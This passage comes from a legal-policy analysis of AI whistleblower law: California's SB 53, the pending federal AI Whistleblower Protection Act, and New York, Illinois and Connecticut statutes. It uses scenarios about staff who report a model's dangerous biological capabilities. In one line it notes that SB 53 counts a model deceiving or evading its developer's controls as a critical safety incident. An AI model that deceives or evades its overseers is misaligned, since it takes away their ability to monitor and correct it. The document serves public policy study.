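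Earlier versions of the bill covered more people. The March 2025 draft protected every employee, along with corporate officers and the contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, legislators narrowed this group between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. When the Public Press asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to explain the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details.

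### Which employees are responsible for safety

A "covered employee" must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI sets out two ways to read this requirement. The narrow reading covers the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risks. The broad reading could cover a substantial share of the company. It could include anyone in information security, for example, because they help prevent unauthorized access to a model's weights, which can be a critical safety incident.

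The broad reading has more support in the text than its critics acknowledge. The Labor Code's list of critical safety incidents, which FindLaw reproduces, is wider than the Business and Professions Code's list for company reports. It adds property damage from interference with a model's weights and covers foundation models below the computing threshold. The whistleblower chapter uses the term "critical safety incident" only to define covered employees, so the extra words about property and smaller models have no effect unless they enlarge that group.

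They could be left over from an earlier draft, since the September amendments removed property damage from the company's reporting duty. But courts usually assume that differences in wording are deliberate, and the Act's instruction to construe it liberally supports the same reading.

Luskin makes the group look smaller than it is by leaving out one of the four incidents, deception by a model, which covers researchers who watch for models evading their developer's controls. The list limits who may report a danger, though Luskin and the San Francisco Public Press treat it as a limit on what staff may report. A covered employee's report doesn't have to concern her own speciality, so a security engineer who is covered because she guards the weights can also report the biological test result if she learns of it.

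The history of the bill supports a narrower reading. In the March draft, the phrase "assessing, managing, or addressing" determined which contractors and advisers were protected, and they only had to be "involved with" that work. In September, legislators applied the phrase to employees and changed "involved with" to "responsible for", which suggests an assigned duty. That amendment would have achieved very little if everyone whose work touched on safety counted. The Act also refers to "employees who are not covered employees", so the definition must exclude some employees.

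A court could follow both the law's text and its history by covering anyone assigned to control one of these risks, whatever their team. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered.

In the engineer variant, whether she is in the protected group depends on her duties. If she only builds features, she is not. If she also configures the filters that block dangerous requests, or decides which customers get access to the model, she is arguably "addressing" a risk, and a job description that lists this work would be good evidence.

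A company's notices may also help an engineer show that she is covered. The company must notify covered employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by writing to each of them every year. If it chooses letters, it has to decide who is covered, and an engineer who received one could show it to a court. She could still qualify without a letter, because the definition depends on her responsibilities.

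### Contractors and outside testers

The September amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, so outside red-teamers and auditors have no protection under them (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). In Europe, the Directive would cover them.

A long-term contractor whom the developer hires directly has a fairly strong argument that she is really an employee. The Labor Code presumes that a person who works for pay is an employee. To rebut the presumption, the company normally has to prove that it doesn't control how she works, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that she runs an established business of her own in that line of work. A frontier developer that tests its models constantly would struggle to show that testing is outside its usual business.

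A contractor who has spent a year working beside the safety team has a good chance of counting as an employee, and if she does, her duties would make her a covered employee. A consultant with her own company and several clients is much less likely to qualify, partly because the Labor Code exempts some professional services and dealings between businesses.

A tester employed by an evaluation company is usually not also the developer's employee, though a court might treat both companies as her employers if the developer directs her daily work. Section 1107.1 binds only frontier developers, so it doesn't stop her firm from dismissing her for reporting a danger. Section 1102.5 should protect her from her firm if she reports a violation of law to a government agency, even if the violation isn't her employer's. But neither section stops the developer from cancelling the firm's contract or cutting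 off its access to the model. An evaluation firm has few possible clients, so its managers have a commercial reason to keep her quiet. According to the Institute for Law & AI, evaluation providers also have no protection if they help a government investigation.

Unpaid red-teamers have even less protection, because the presumption of employment applies only to people who work for pay. A volunteer who finds the capability therefore has no claim under either section. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide published by AIWI, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend protecting outside firms that assess critical risks, those firms' workers, consultants, board members, job applicants and former employees.

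Former employees matter because people often leave a company before they speak out. An employee who resigns in protest and calls the Attorney General a month later no longer has the job that made her a covered employee, but the company can still cancel her shares or give her a bad reference. Although a court might decide that her old job qualifies her for protection, she would be safer reporting before she resigns.

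The Institute for Law & AI also criticises SB 53 for not protecting relatives, since both partners in Bay Area couples often work in AI. Section 1102.5 partly fills this gap by forbidding an employer to punish an employee because a family member made a report that the section protects. A husband at the same company is therefore protected if his wife reports a violation, but perhaps not if she reports only a danger.

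### The case for a small group

Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defends the narrower version. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people have these protections, more may use them unfairly against companies. He also took developers' worries about trade secrets seriously. The Institute for Law & AI also sees an advantage in the narrower version, because the people responsible for these risks are likely to judge them best, so their reports should be better informed. A state office with few AI specialists might well prefer to receive fewer, more careful reports.

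Other parts of the Act already address these reasonable concerns. An employee with little evidence fails the reasonable cause test whatever her job. The Act also gives trade secrets some protection by limiting who may receive a report, exempting reports from the California Public Records Act, and directing the Attorney General to strongly consider trade-secret risks before passing a report on. The safety team knows many of the most sensitive secrets, so restricting whistleblower protection to that team does little to keep those secrets inside the company.

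A small group can also miss the information. In the engineer variant, nobody on the safety team has found the capability. The engineer could tell a colleague on that team, who could then report the danger with full protection, but she herself has no protection for telling the colleague. At most companies, passing on a worrying result would cause her no trouble. She needs protection if her managers tell her to drop it and she raises it again.

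### Where a report may go

A covered employee can report to a manager, a covered colleague with power to act, the Attorney General or a federal authority. Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the United States'. This makes little difference, because the Act lets staff use the state Attorney General's hotline and the US Attorney General is a federal authority.

The Act may not protect employees who report to Congress. It doesn't define "federal authority", and both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt that the term includes members of Congress. A committee holding an inquiry is more likely to qualify than a single senator. If the company has broken the law, the employee can rely on section 1102.5, which covers information given to "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". An employee who privately briefed a senator about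 a dangerous but lawful model would risk having no protection.

The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, but the Act lets it forward covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, so the drafters evidently expected it to receive some. An employee who reports to the Office could therefore argue that the Act protects her, but she has little reason to take the risk, because the Attorney General has the same power to forward her report.

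California's law also doesn't protect staff who go to the press or the public, even if the danger is imminent. The EU Whistleblower Directive sometimes would. Ganz and Koch want at least a narrow exception for imminent danger, although they call protection for public disclosure unprecedented in the United States. That claim is too strong, because Teresa Chambers won protection for telling a newspaper about a shortage of park police, though she was a federal employee and not a private one. The objection to going public is also stronger for biological capabilities than for a police shortage, because a news story could tell an attacker which model to use.

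Critics also worry about confidentiality once a report leaves the company. The Institute for Law & AI says that the external channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality. But according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Attorney General, or the agency that takes over a hotline call, must keep the identities of the caller and her employer confidential during the initial review. The employee can't be sure what will happen to her name after that. From January 2027, the Attorney General must also produce an annual summary of covered employees' reports without compromising the employees' confidentiality.

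### The anonymous channel inside the company

A large frontier developer must send monthly updates to anyone who uses its anonymous channel. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

The quarterly rule could be the most useful part of this in the running case. So far the employee has told only her managers. If she submits the finding through the channel, the directors should hear about it within about three months. The company would then find it harder to claim it acted in good faith when it later assured customers that the model was below the threshold.

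Anonymity protects her much less, because only a few people may have run the assessment and her managers already know her views. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company can make reporters even easier to identify by opening the channel only to covered employees, which shrinks the pool of possible reporters. In July 2025, the bill still opened the channel to employees generally, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Institute for Law & AI thinks other staff probably have protection if they use the channel to report a violation, but it isn't clear that companies will give them access.

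The Act requires the process to be "reasonable" but doesn't specify who should run it. In-house lawyers have a duty to the company, not to the reporter, and an executive in charge of the channel could be the subject of a complaint. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board oversee it, independently of the executives and the legal team. SB 53 would allow this but doesn't require it.

### Confidentiality agreements and equity

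Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, points out that SB 53's ban on contracts that prevent protected reports applies to non-disparagement agreements as well as confidentiality agreements. The equivalent ban in section 1102.5 mentions only rules, regulations and policies. The engineer could argue that an agreement every new employee must sign is effectively a policy, but her position is less certain than it would be under SB 53.

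The law's ban protects only reports to the listed recipients, so a company can still lawfully pay an employee never to criticise it in public, as long as the agreement leaves her free to talk to managers and the authorities.

The pressure to sign often comes from equity, the shares or similar interests that make up much of the pay at AI companies. Ganz and Koch, using self-reported data, put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) from equity. Equity usually vests over several years, and an employee who loses her job loses whatever has not yet vested. Even vested shares may be hard to sell, because a private company can control when its staff may sell and who may take part. The company can therefore keep leverage over an employee long after she leaves.

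William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told a Senate hearing that September that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that they had signed it, the San Francisco Public Press reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, had equity worth about $1.7 million at stake, according to Gantt.

If a company cancelled a current employee's shares because she had called the Attorney General, a court would very probably treat that as retaliation, although SB 53 doesn't mention equity in its remedies. The law's clause on lost share value concerns only how to count the harm from a model and doesn't limit what an employee can recover, so the San Francisco Public Press is wrong to suggest that it stops a whistleblower from suing over a fall in the value of shares. An employee has far less protection if the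 company cancels her shares because she spoke to a reporter.

Federal securities law deals with silencing agreements more aggressively. Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, prohibits anyone from impeding a person from contacting the agency's staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can penalize a company for the agreement itself. In 2015 it fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 over a form warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of nobody whom the form had stopped from coming forward.

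That approach suits the problem because when an agreement keeps an employee silent, there is no report and therefore no retaliation to sue over. An employee who reads that she may not talk might believe it even if no court would enforce the clause. Under SB 53, a company may face no penalty for an illegal clause until an employee challenges it.

Rule 21F-17 protects any individual, including contractors and volunteers, and the SEC has used it against privately held companies. But it covers only communications with the SEC about securities law, and employees depend on the agency to enforce it. It wouldn't apply to a clause that only barred an employee from telling health officials about a dangerous model. If the clause barred her from discussing the model with anyone, it would also stop her from telling the SEC that the company had misled investors about it, so the SEC could act against the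 whole clause.

A 2016 federal trade-secrets law also gives outsiders some help by granting immunity to individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. In the contractor variant, the developer couldn't win a trade-secrets claim against the contractor for giving the Attorney General test results showing that it had broken a promise in its framework. The developer could still end her contract, and the immunity doesn't cover reports of a danger when no violation of law is suspected.

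### What retaliation costs the company

SB 53 sets no fine of its own for retaliation, so the maximum is still the $10,000 in section 1102.5. An engineer on the median pay that Ganz and Koch report earns that much in less than a week. An employee who reports a danger that involves no violation may not be able to claim even that amount, because the penalty is in section 1102.5 and not in SB 53.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation only for breaches of the Act's main duties, not for retaliation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) could give the impression that the penalty covers both, because it mentions this power alongside the employee's right to sue. A large developer that dismisses an employee for exposing a lie about a model therefore risks a fine of up to $10,000 for the dismissal,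 compared with up to $1 million for the lie.

The best reply is that private lawsuits will deter companies more than the fine. If the safety employee earned the median pay at Anthropic and a court awarded her two years of it, the company would owe her about $1.1 million, which is more than the penalty for the lie. The court could also order the company to pay her legal fees, and SB 53 improves her chances of winning by shifting the burden of proof.

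This reply holds only if she can recover damages, and Luskin objects that the Act doesn't spell out back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. Greenberg Traurig, in advice written for employers, says that covered employees may pursue damages for any harm they suffer. That is probably right, because it would be strange to let an employee sue, ease her burden of proof and pay her lawyers, but give her nothing for her lost salary. The Act also preserves remedies under other state laws. But until a court decides, a company can use the doubt to negotiate a smaller settlement.

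Luskin also criticises SB 53 for permitting agreements that send disputes to private arbitration, where the public may never learn what the employee found. Federal arbitration law overrides most state bans on such agreements, so California could not easily have prohibited them, and Congress would have to act.

An injunction may be the safety employee's fastest remedy. A court can grant one if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated section 1107.1, and it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order stays in force while the company appeals. If the company suspended her after she called the Attorney General, a judge could put her back to work long before a trial, perhaps in time for her next shares to vest. Speed matters even more to staff on employer-sponsored visas, a group that Ganz and Koch single out. Workers on the common H-1B visa usually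 have no more than 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. An injunction wouldn't stop the company from disciplining the safety employee for unrelated conduct, so the two sides would probably dispute the company's motive from the start.

Ganz and Koch would strengthen all this with doubled back pay, explicit protection for equity, a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, and fines set as a proportion of revenue. Such fines would address a weakness in the argument for private lawsuits, which is that damages mostly depend on what the employee lost, while the company's incentive to silence her depends on what the model earns. If withdrawing the model would cost the company $200 million in sales, paying her $2 million in damages would be far less expensive.

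## The view that any substantial danger should be reportable

SB 53 limits what staff may report as well as who may report it. It protects an employee who reports a danger only if the danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Advocates of a broader rule would drop those thresholds and let staff tell the authorities about any serious danger to the public, even one that threatens only 15 people.

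The best argument for this view is that a threshold designed for regulating companies is poorly suited to deciding which reports to protect. SB 53 uses the same definition of catastrophic risk for both purposes. Frameworks, risk assessments and audits are expensive, so legislators have a reason to require them only for the gravest risks, but a report costs very little. If an employee exaggerates a danger, an official wastes a few hours, whereas if she stays silent out of caution, the authorities may not learn of the danger until it has harmed people.

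An employee would also struggle to apply the figures. She may know exactly how a model performed in a test, but the number of victims depends on who uses the model, what materials they can obtain and which filters another team has installed. This uncertainty hardly matters for a biological weapon, which could easily kill thousands, but it is a serious problem for someone who discovers that a model gives good advice on contaminating the water in an apartment building, where there might be 40 victims or 60.

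The figures also exclude some dangers that most people would want to hear about. Model B, in the earlier example, had a 90% chance of contributing to an attack with exactly 50 victims, one too few for SB 53. Another example is a chatbot that feeds its users' delusions, a harm that Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions in support of a federal law. Such a chatbot might injure hundreds of people, but each in a separate incident.

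Many of the most serious risks are not yet illegal, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, so staff can't always report a violation instead of a danger. They imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body beforehand, and think it is unclear whether she would have had any protection. SB 53 would probably not have protected her if she had predicted what actually happened, since the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

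### What the federal bill would let people report

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (US Congress, 2025) would protect AI workers across the United States who report dangers, with no casualty threshold. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could allow someone to steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or near the state of the art, even if no one has done so. A model that is good at hacking is not itself a security vulnerability in this sense, so the safety employee could use this part of the bill only if she also found, for example, that the company was guarding the dangerous model's weights badly.

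The definition of an AI violation covers any violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, and also a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The second part could cover the running case. It sets no minimum number of victims and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. It also lacks SB 53's list of qualifying model conduct and SB 53's exclusion for information available elsewhere, so the managers could not rule out coverage by showing that the model's advice falls short of "expert-level assistance". In the cyber variant, whether a person directs the attack does not matter, and an employee worried about foreign hackers could rely on the reference to national security.

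The first part is less useful to her, because a broken promise in a company's framework violates California law, not federal law. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to add violations of state AI laws to that part. Even without that amendment, she could use the broken promise as evidence, because a company that ignores a result above its own published threshold will struggle to argue that it responded appropriately.

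The employee would need to reasonably believe that the conduct was an AI vulnerability or violation. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes this requirement as acting in good faith, but the bill uses a more demanding, objective test.

### The requirement that the company failed to respond

The words "failure to appropriately respond" are the weakest part of the bill. According to Gitau and colleagues, no other federal whistleblower law contains them. They object that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. They also fear that a company could point to any response, however cosmetic, and claim that the employee had nothing to report.

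This slightly overstates her burden, because she would need only a reasonable belief on each point. As in Europe, a model that still answers her test questions months later would support that belief. In the running example, the managers have done nothing about a finding on biological weapons, which is hard to call an appropriate response.

The timing problem under section 1102.5 is more serious here. If her managers fire her on the afternoon she first tells them, they could argue that she had reported a danger but no failure to respond. SB 53 would protect that first message if the danger met its definition, so at that stage the Californian law protects her better than the broader federal bill. She could reduce the risk by also reporting any earlier failure, such as a colleague's warning that the managers had ignored.

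Some such requirement is defensible when staff go outside the company. A developer that has withdrawn the model and is working on a repair might fairly ask for time before an employee calls a regulator. But the bill applies the same requirement to a conversation with a supervisor, where it serves no obvious purpose. Gitau and colleagues would delete it, which would protect any report of a substantial and specific danger. Congress could instead keep it for external reports only.

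The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so an employee could argue that it was inappropriate for a company to keep a dangerous ability secret, even if it blocked most dangerous requests. She could make this argument if health officials needed to know about the ability, or if someone had already copied the model. A court might accept it for a grave danger, but if the safeguards worked well, she would be relying on a contested reading of the bill.

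### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays them for their work. There is no revenue or computing threshold, so staff at a small developer would have the same protection as staff at OpenAI.

The engineer would therefore no longer need to show that she is responsible for safety. In the contractor variant, the tester would be protected from retaliation by the developer if it paid her directly. That protection would continue after the contract ended, when a bad reference or blacklisting could still damage her career.

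A tester who works for an evaluation company has a weaker claim. Her own employer could not punish her, but Gitau and colleagues conclude that the bill would not protect her from the developer, because the developer does not pay her. Some evaluators have an even weaker connection to developers because they work with them through unpaid partnerships. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering any person or organisation with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Congress closed a similar gap in 2010, when it extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to subsidiaries of listed companies. Officials had rejected many early complaints under that law because the employee worked for a private subsidiary.

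Under the bill, an employee could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to act, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. This would settle the doubt in California about a private briefing to a senator. The bill does not limit "agency" to federal agencies, so California's Attorney General should qualify, although Gitau and colleagues would prefer Congress to name state officials explicitly. The bill does not protect public disclosure, even after every official channel has failed.

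The bill also does not cover refusals to follow an order. If managers ordered the safety employee to sign a false summary of her results, she could report the order but would have no express federal protection for refusing it.

### From a Labor Department complaint to a jury

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under the procedure Congress created for airline workers. The burdens of proof would be the same as in California. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and have a jury trial.

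An employee can't sue until she has complained to the department. The airline procedure gives workers only 90 days to complain, and the bill does not set a different period. The six years that both Legal 500 and Gitau and colleagues mention is the limit for lawsuits, so an employee who relied on it and waited a year to complain might well lose her claim.

A whistleblower who won would get her job back with the same seniority, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add early injunctions. The airline procedure already provides some early relief, because an investigator who finds reasonable cause must issue a preliminary order, and an employer's objection does not suspend an order to reinstate her. The investigator is supposed to make that finding within 60 days, about as long as a worker on an H-1B visa can stay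 in the country without a job.

The bill doesn't mention equity, so a court might not count it when calculating a whistleblower's back pay. At Anthropic's median pay, double back pay for two years would be about $2.2 million with equity. Without it, she would receive about half that, which is roughly what she would have earned in those two years anyway. Gitau and colleagues note that case law on unvested equity is unsettled.

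The company would pay no separate fine. Gitau and colleagues propose civil penalties of up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. They also propose prison terms for managers who deliberately retaliate.

Under the bill in Congress, no agreement could waive an employee's rights or force her into private arbitration before she seeks relief. California cannot easily impose such limits itself. But a company could still ask new staff to sign a broad confidentiality agreement. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that such agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them. They propose copying the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in the 2024 financial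 year, including one with an $18 million penalty.

### Three routes through Congress

The bill has not yet become law. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it, according to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version, which US Congress lists as H.R. 3460. It went to the Committee on Education and Workforce.

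In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered them.

In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can stop. Legal 500 reports that he made the attempt and that the bill was still pending on 5 November, but does not name an objector or give a reason. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's may have been one of them.

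The objection to a different bill is better documented. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected to Senator John Kennedy's bill to require an emergency off switch in advanced models. Paul worried that an open-ended mandate would affect uses throughout the economy, such as software for prescribing drugs. His argument doesn't easily apply to a whistleblower law, which wouldn't require anyone to redesign a product, although Grassley's bill also defines AI very broadly.

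As of 1 December, lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An amendment becomes law only if it is in the final version that both chambers pass. If the whistleblower protections do not pass, either in the defence bill or on their own, before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the whistleblower bill will expire and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it. That should be easier because Democrats will then control both chambers and three of the bill's original Senate sponsors were Democrats, but the bill will compete with many other AI proposals.

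### What a national standard would do to SB 53

Other federal bills could weaken California's protections before Congress replaces them. In 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported that the draft would preempt, or override, state laws on AI development for three years. Sayidali and colleagues note that the draft had its own whistleblower protections, including a reasonable-belief standard and a ban on forced arbitration.

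In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of that framework as the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, independent audits and incident reports among the requirements, but no protection from retaliation. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to the committees on energy and commerce and on science, not to the committee that has the whistleblower bill. An unofficial summary by PolicyRisk (2026) mentions a confidential way to report critical safety incidents. That might help hide a reporter's name, but it would not stop a company from dismissing her, and the running case involves no incident to report.

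Preemption under the draft Great American AI Act could remove California's protection for employees who report danger but leave its protection for those who report violations. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which covers reports of danger, applies only to frontier developers and is much more vulnerable to preemption. Section 1102.5, which covers reports of violations, applies to every industry, so a court would probably not treat it as a law on AI development. The draft's own whistleblower clause might fill the gap, but the gap would remain if Congress passed the preemption without that clause.

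The FRONTIER Act's "uniform national standard" covers transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk. On a natural reading, it would override SB 53's duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, but not a rule about dismissing employees. A company might still argue that calling the Attorney General counts as reporting catastrophic risk. That argument seems weak, but a dismissed employee could need a year in court to defeat it.

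Even if section 1107.1 survived, preemption would change which violations staff can report. An employee could no longer report her company for breaking a California framework duty that had ceased to bind it. She could use section 1102.5 to report a breach of the new federal duties, since that section covers federal law. The same breach would count as an AI violation under Grassley's bill, so the FRONTIER Act would work better alongside that bill than alone.

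Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that by December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preempt only state laws less strict than the Act itself. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. That version would be much safer for Californian staff, because a company could not argue that section 1107.1 is less strict than a federal law with no rule on retaliation.

### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

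Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws protect only reports of violations, and they name New York as the exception. SB 53 and Illinois's general whistleblower law are also exceptions.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects workers in every industry who report an activity, policy or practice that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Until January 2022, the worker also had to show a violation of law. Selling a dangerous model is an activity of the company, so the safety employee would be protected from her first message to her managers, without waiting for them to fail to respond. The section also covers former employees and individual contractors, and protection doesn't depend on a worker's job duties, so the engineer could use it.

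A New York worker must make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before going to a public body. The employee in the running case has already done so. The law waives this requirement in several situations, including when the danger is imminent and serious or when the worker reasonably believes her supervisor knows about the practice and will not correct it. A worker has two years to sue.

Under an amendment that took effect in January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act lets an employee report a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety to a supervisor or a government agency, if she believes in good faith that the danger exists. Lessig wanted this standard for California, and it would help the colleague who had only noticed some worrying answers in the customer logs. SB 315, Illinois's new frontier AI law, takes effect in January 2027. It defines a critical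 safety incident the same way SB 53 does, so the running case still wouldn't be a reportable incident under it, but the Whistleblower Act doesn't require such an incident.

Two Connecticut statutes older than the state's 2026 AI law also apply to AI staff. Section 31-51m of the General Statutes protects employees who report violations of law to a public body, so it does not cover reports of lawful dangers. Section 31-51q, unusually, stops private employers from punishing certain speech on matters of public concern. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that this section can protect even speech that is part of an employee's job, if it concerns serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. A safety employee who reported a dangerous AI capability would have a good argument under that case. But the section does not protect speech that substantially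 interferes with her work or working relationships, and her managers would surely say that hers did.

| Law | Does it protect a report of a capability when no incident has occurred? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (section 1107.1) | Yes, if it creates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Employees with safety duties only |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Yes, if the company's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger | Usually notify the employer before a public body |
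| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Yes, on a good-faith belief in a substantial and specific danger | Genuinely independent contractors probably fall outside it |
| Connecticut, section 31-51q | Arguably, as speech about a threat to health or safety | A court weighs disruption at work |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Yes, once the company has failed to respond appropriately | Outside evaluators lack protection from the developer |

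These state laws normally protect people who work in that state. An employee in San Francisco can't choose to be covered by New York's law, but a colleague in the same company's New York office could make the same report with fuller protection.

### Vague standards and weak claims

Employers fairly complain that "substantial and specific" is vague, and that a company could judge much more easily which reports the law covers if the threshold were a figure such as 50 victims. Advocates reply that federal employees have relied on the "substantial and specific" wording for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required a catastrophe.

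The reply is sound, but the federal record also shows the proposal's limits. Judges ask how likely and how near the harm is, as they did in the case of the Park Police chief. Dropping the figures therefore helps most with dangers that are probable but moderate in size, such as Model B. It helps much less in the running case, where the possible harm is already far above 50 victims but it is uncertain whether anyone will use the model to cause it. SB 53 also requires a specific and substantial danger, so the employee would have to win the same argument on this point under either law.

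Congress has also applied this standard to the private sector. Gitau and colleagues cite a 2013 law on federal contractors as a precedent for protecting outside evaluators. The same law, section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code, protects a contractor's employees when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and a parallel statute covers defence contractors. Several frontier developers have sold their models to federal agencies, so some of their staff may already be protected if they report such a danger. They would have to report it to a recipient listed in the law, such as an inspector general, a member of Congress or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. A company would probably argue that the danger must relate to the federal contract, a link that would be easiest to show if an agency used the same model.

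The objection about weak claims is stronger against Grassley's bill than against SB 53, because the bill covers almost any employer that uses machine learning. A warehouse worker who expects to lose his job might warn that the scheduling software is dangerous, then claim he was fired in retaliation. He would probably lose, since he would need to reasonably believe that the software endangered the public, and the bill offers no reward for bringing a claim. The airline procedure also lets the Labor Department order someone who brings a frivolous complaint to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, but the employer would have to spend much more than that on its defence.

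Congress could limit the bill to companies that develop advanced models. That would exempt the warehouse, but it would also exclude a hospital technician who finds that a diagnostic model is missing tumours, and the public would want her report.

Trade secrets are another difficulty, because the bill has no special rules for them and would protect disclosures to any of the 535 voting members of Congress. However, it protects only a "lawful act", so a company could claim that handing over a full set of test results was unlawful. An employee would be safer describing what the tests found and offering the details to an agency that can keep them confidential.

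## The view that companies, not staff, should carry the duty to report

A broader whistleblower law would protect more employees, but the authorities would still learn of a hidden capability only if an employee chose to report it. Some critics think the law should instead require the company to report it. Others, mostly employers and their lawyers, distrust employee reports because the reports may contain dangerous or secret information and may rely on faulty tests.

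### A duty to report capabilities

The Institute for Law & AI objects that SB 53 makes "an unclearly-defined subset of employees", rather than companies, responsible for disclosing catastrophic risks. In the running case, the safety employee risks her career if she reports the danger. Her managers have no express duty to report it and may risk very little by staying silent.

The company is also better placed to report. It can repeat the test, check what customers have asked the model and explain how its filters work, whereas the employee may have seen only her own results. Newsom's expert group said that frontier developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the group drew a parallel with the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

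Competition is another reason for a legal duty. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that without such a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The same reasoning applies to dangers discovered after a model's release. A company that voluntarily discloses that its best-selling model can help with biological weapons may lose customers to a competitor that found the same problem in its own model and kept quiet. If both had to report, the first company would be at less of a disadvantage.

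The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, a response to an early draft of the bill, recommended requiring companies to tell regulators about risks identified through their internal channels, to prevent "sweeping under the rug". Legislators did not adopt the idea. Under the enacted law, directors who learn of a danger through the anonymous channel need not pass it on.

The California Legislature could build such a duty from rules already in SB 53. It could extend the rule on internal-use summaries to models on sale, or require developers to report within 15 days of finding that a released model exceeds a threshold in their own frameworks. In the running case, the 15 days would start when the managers read the employee's assessment, even though the model had hurt nobody.

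Either rule could discourage companies from looking for dangerous capabilities. A company that never retests a released model has no new results to report, and one with vague thresholds can deny that a result exceeded them. The duty to report would therefore need to come with a requirement to retest, which SB 53 does not expressly contain.

### Disputed results and false alarms

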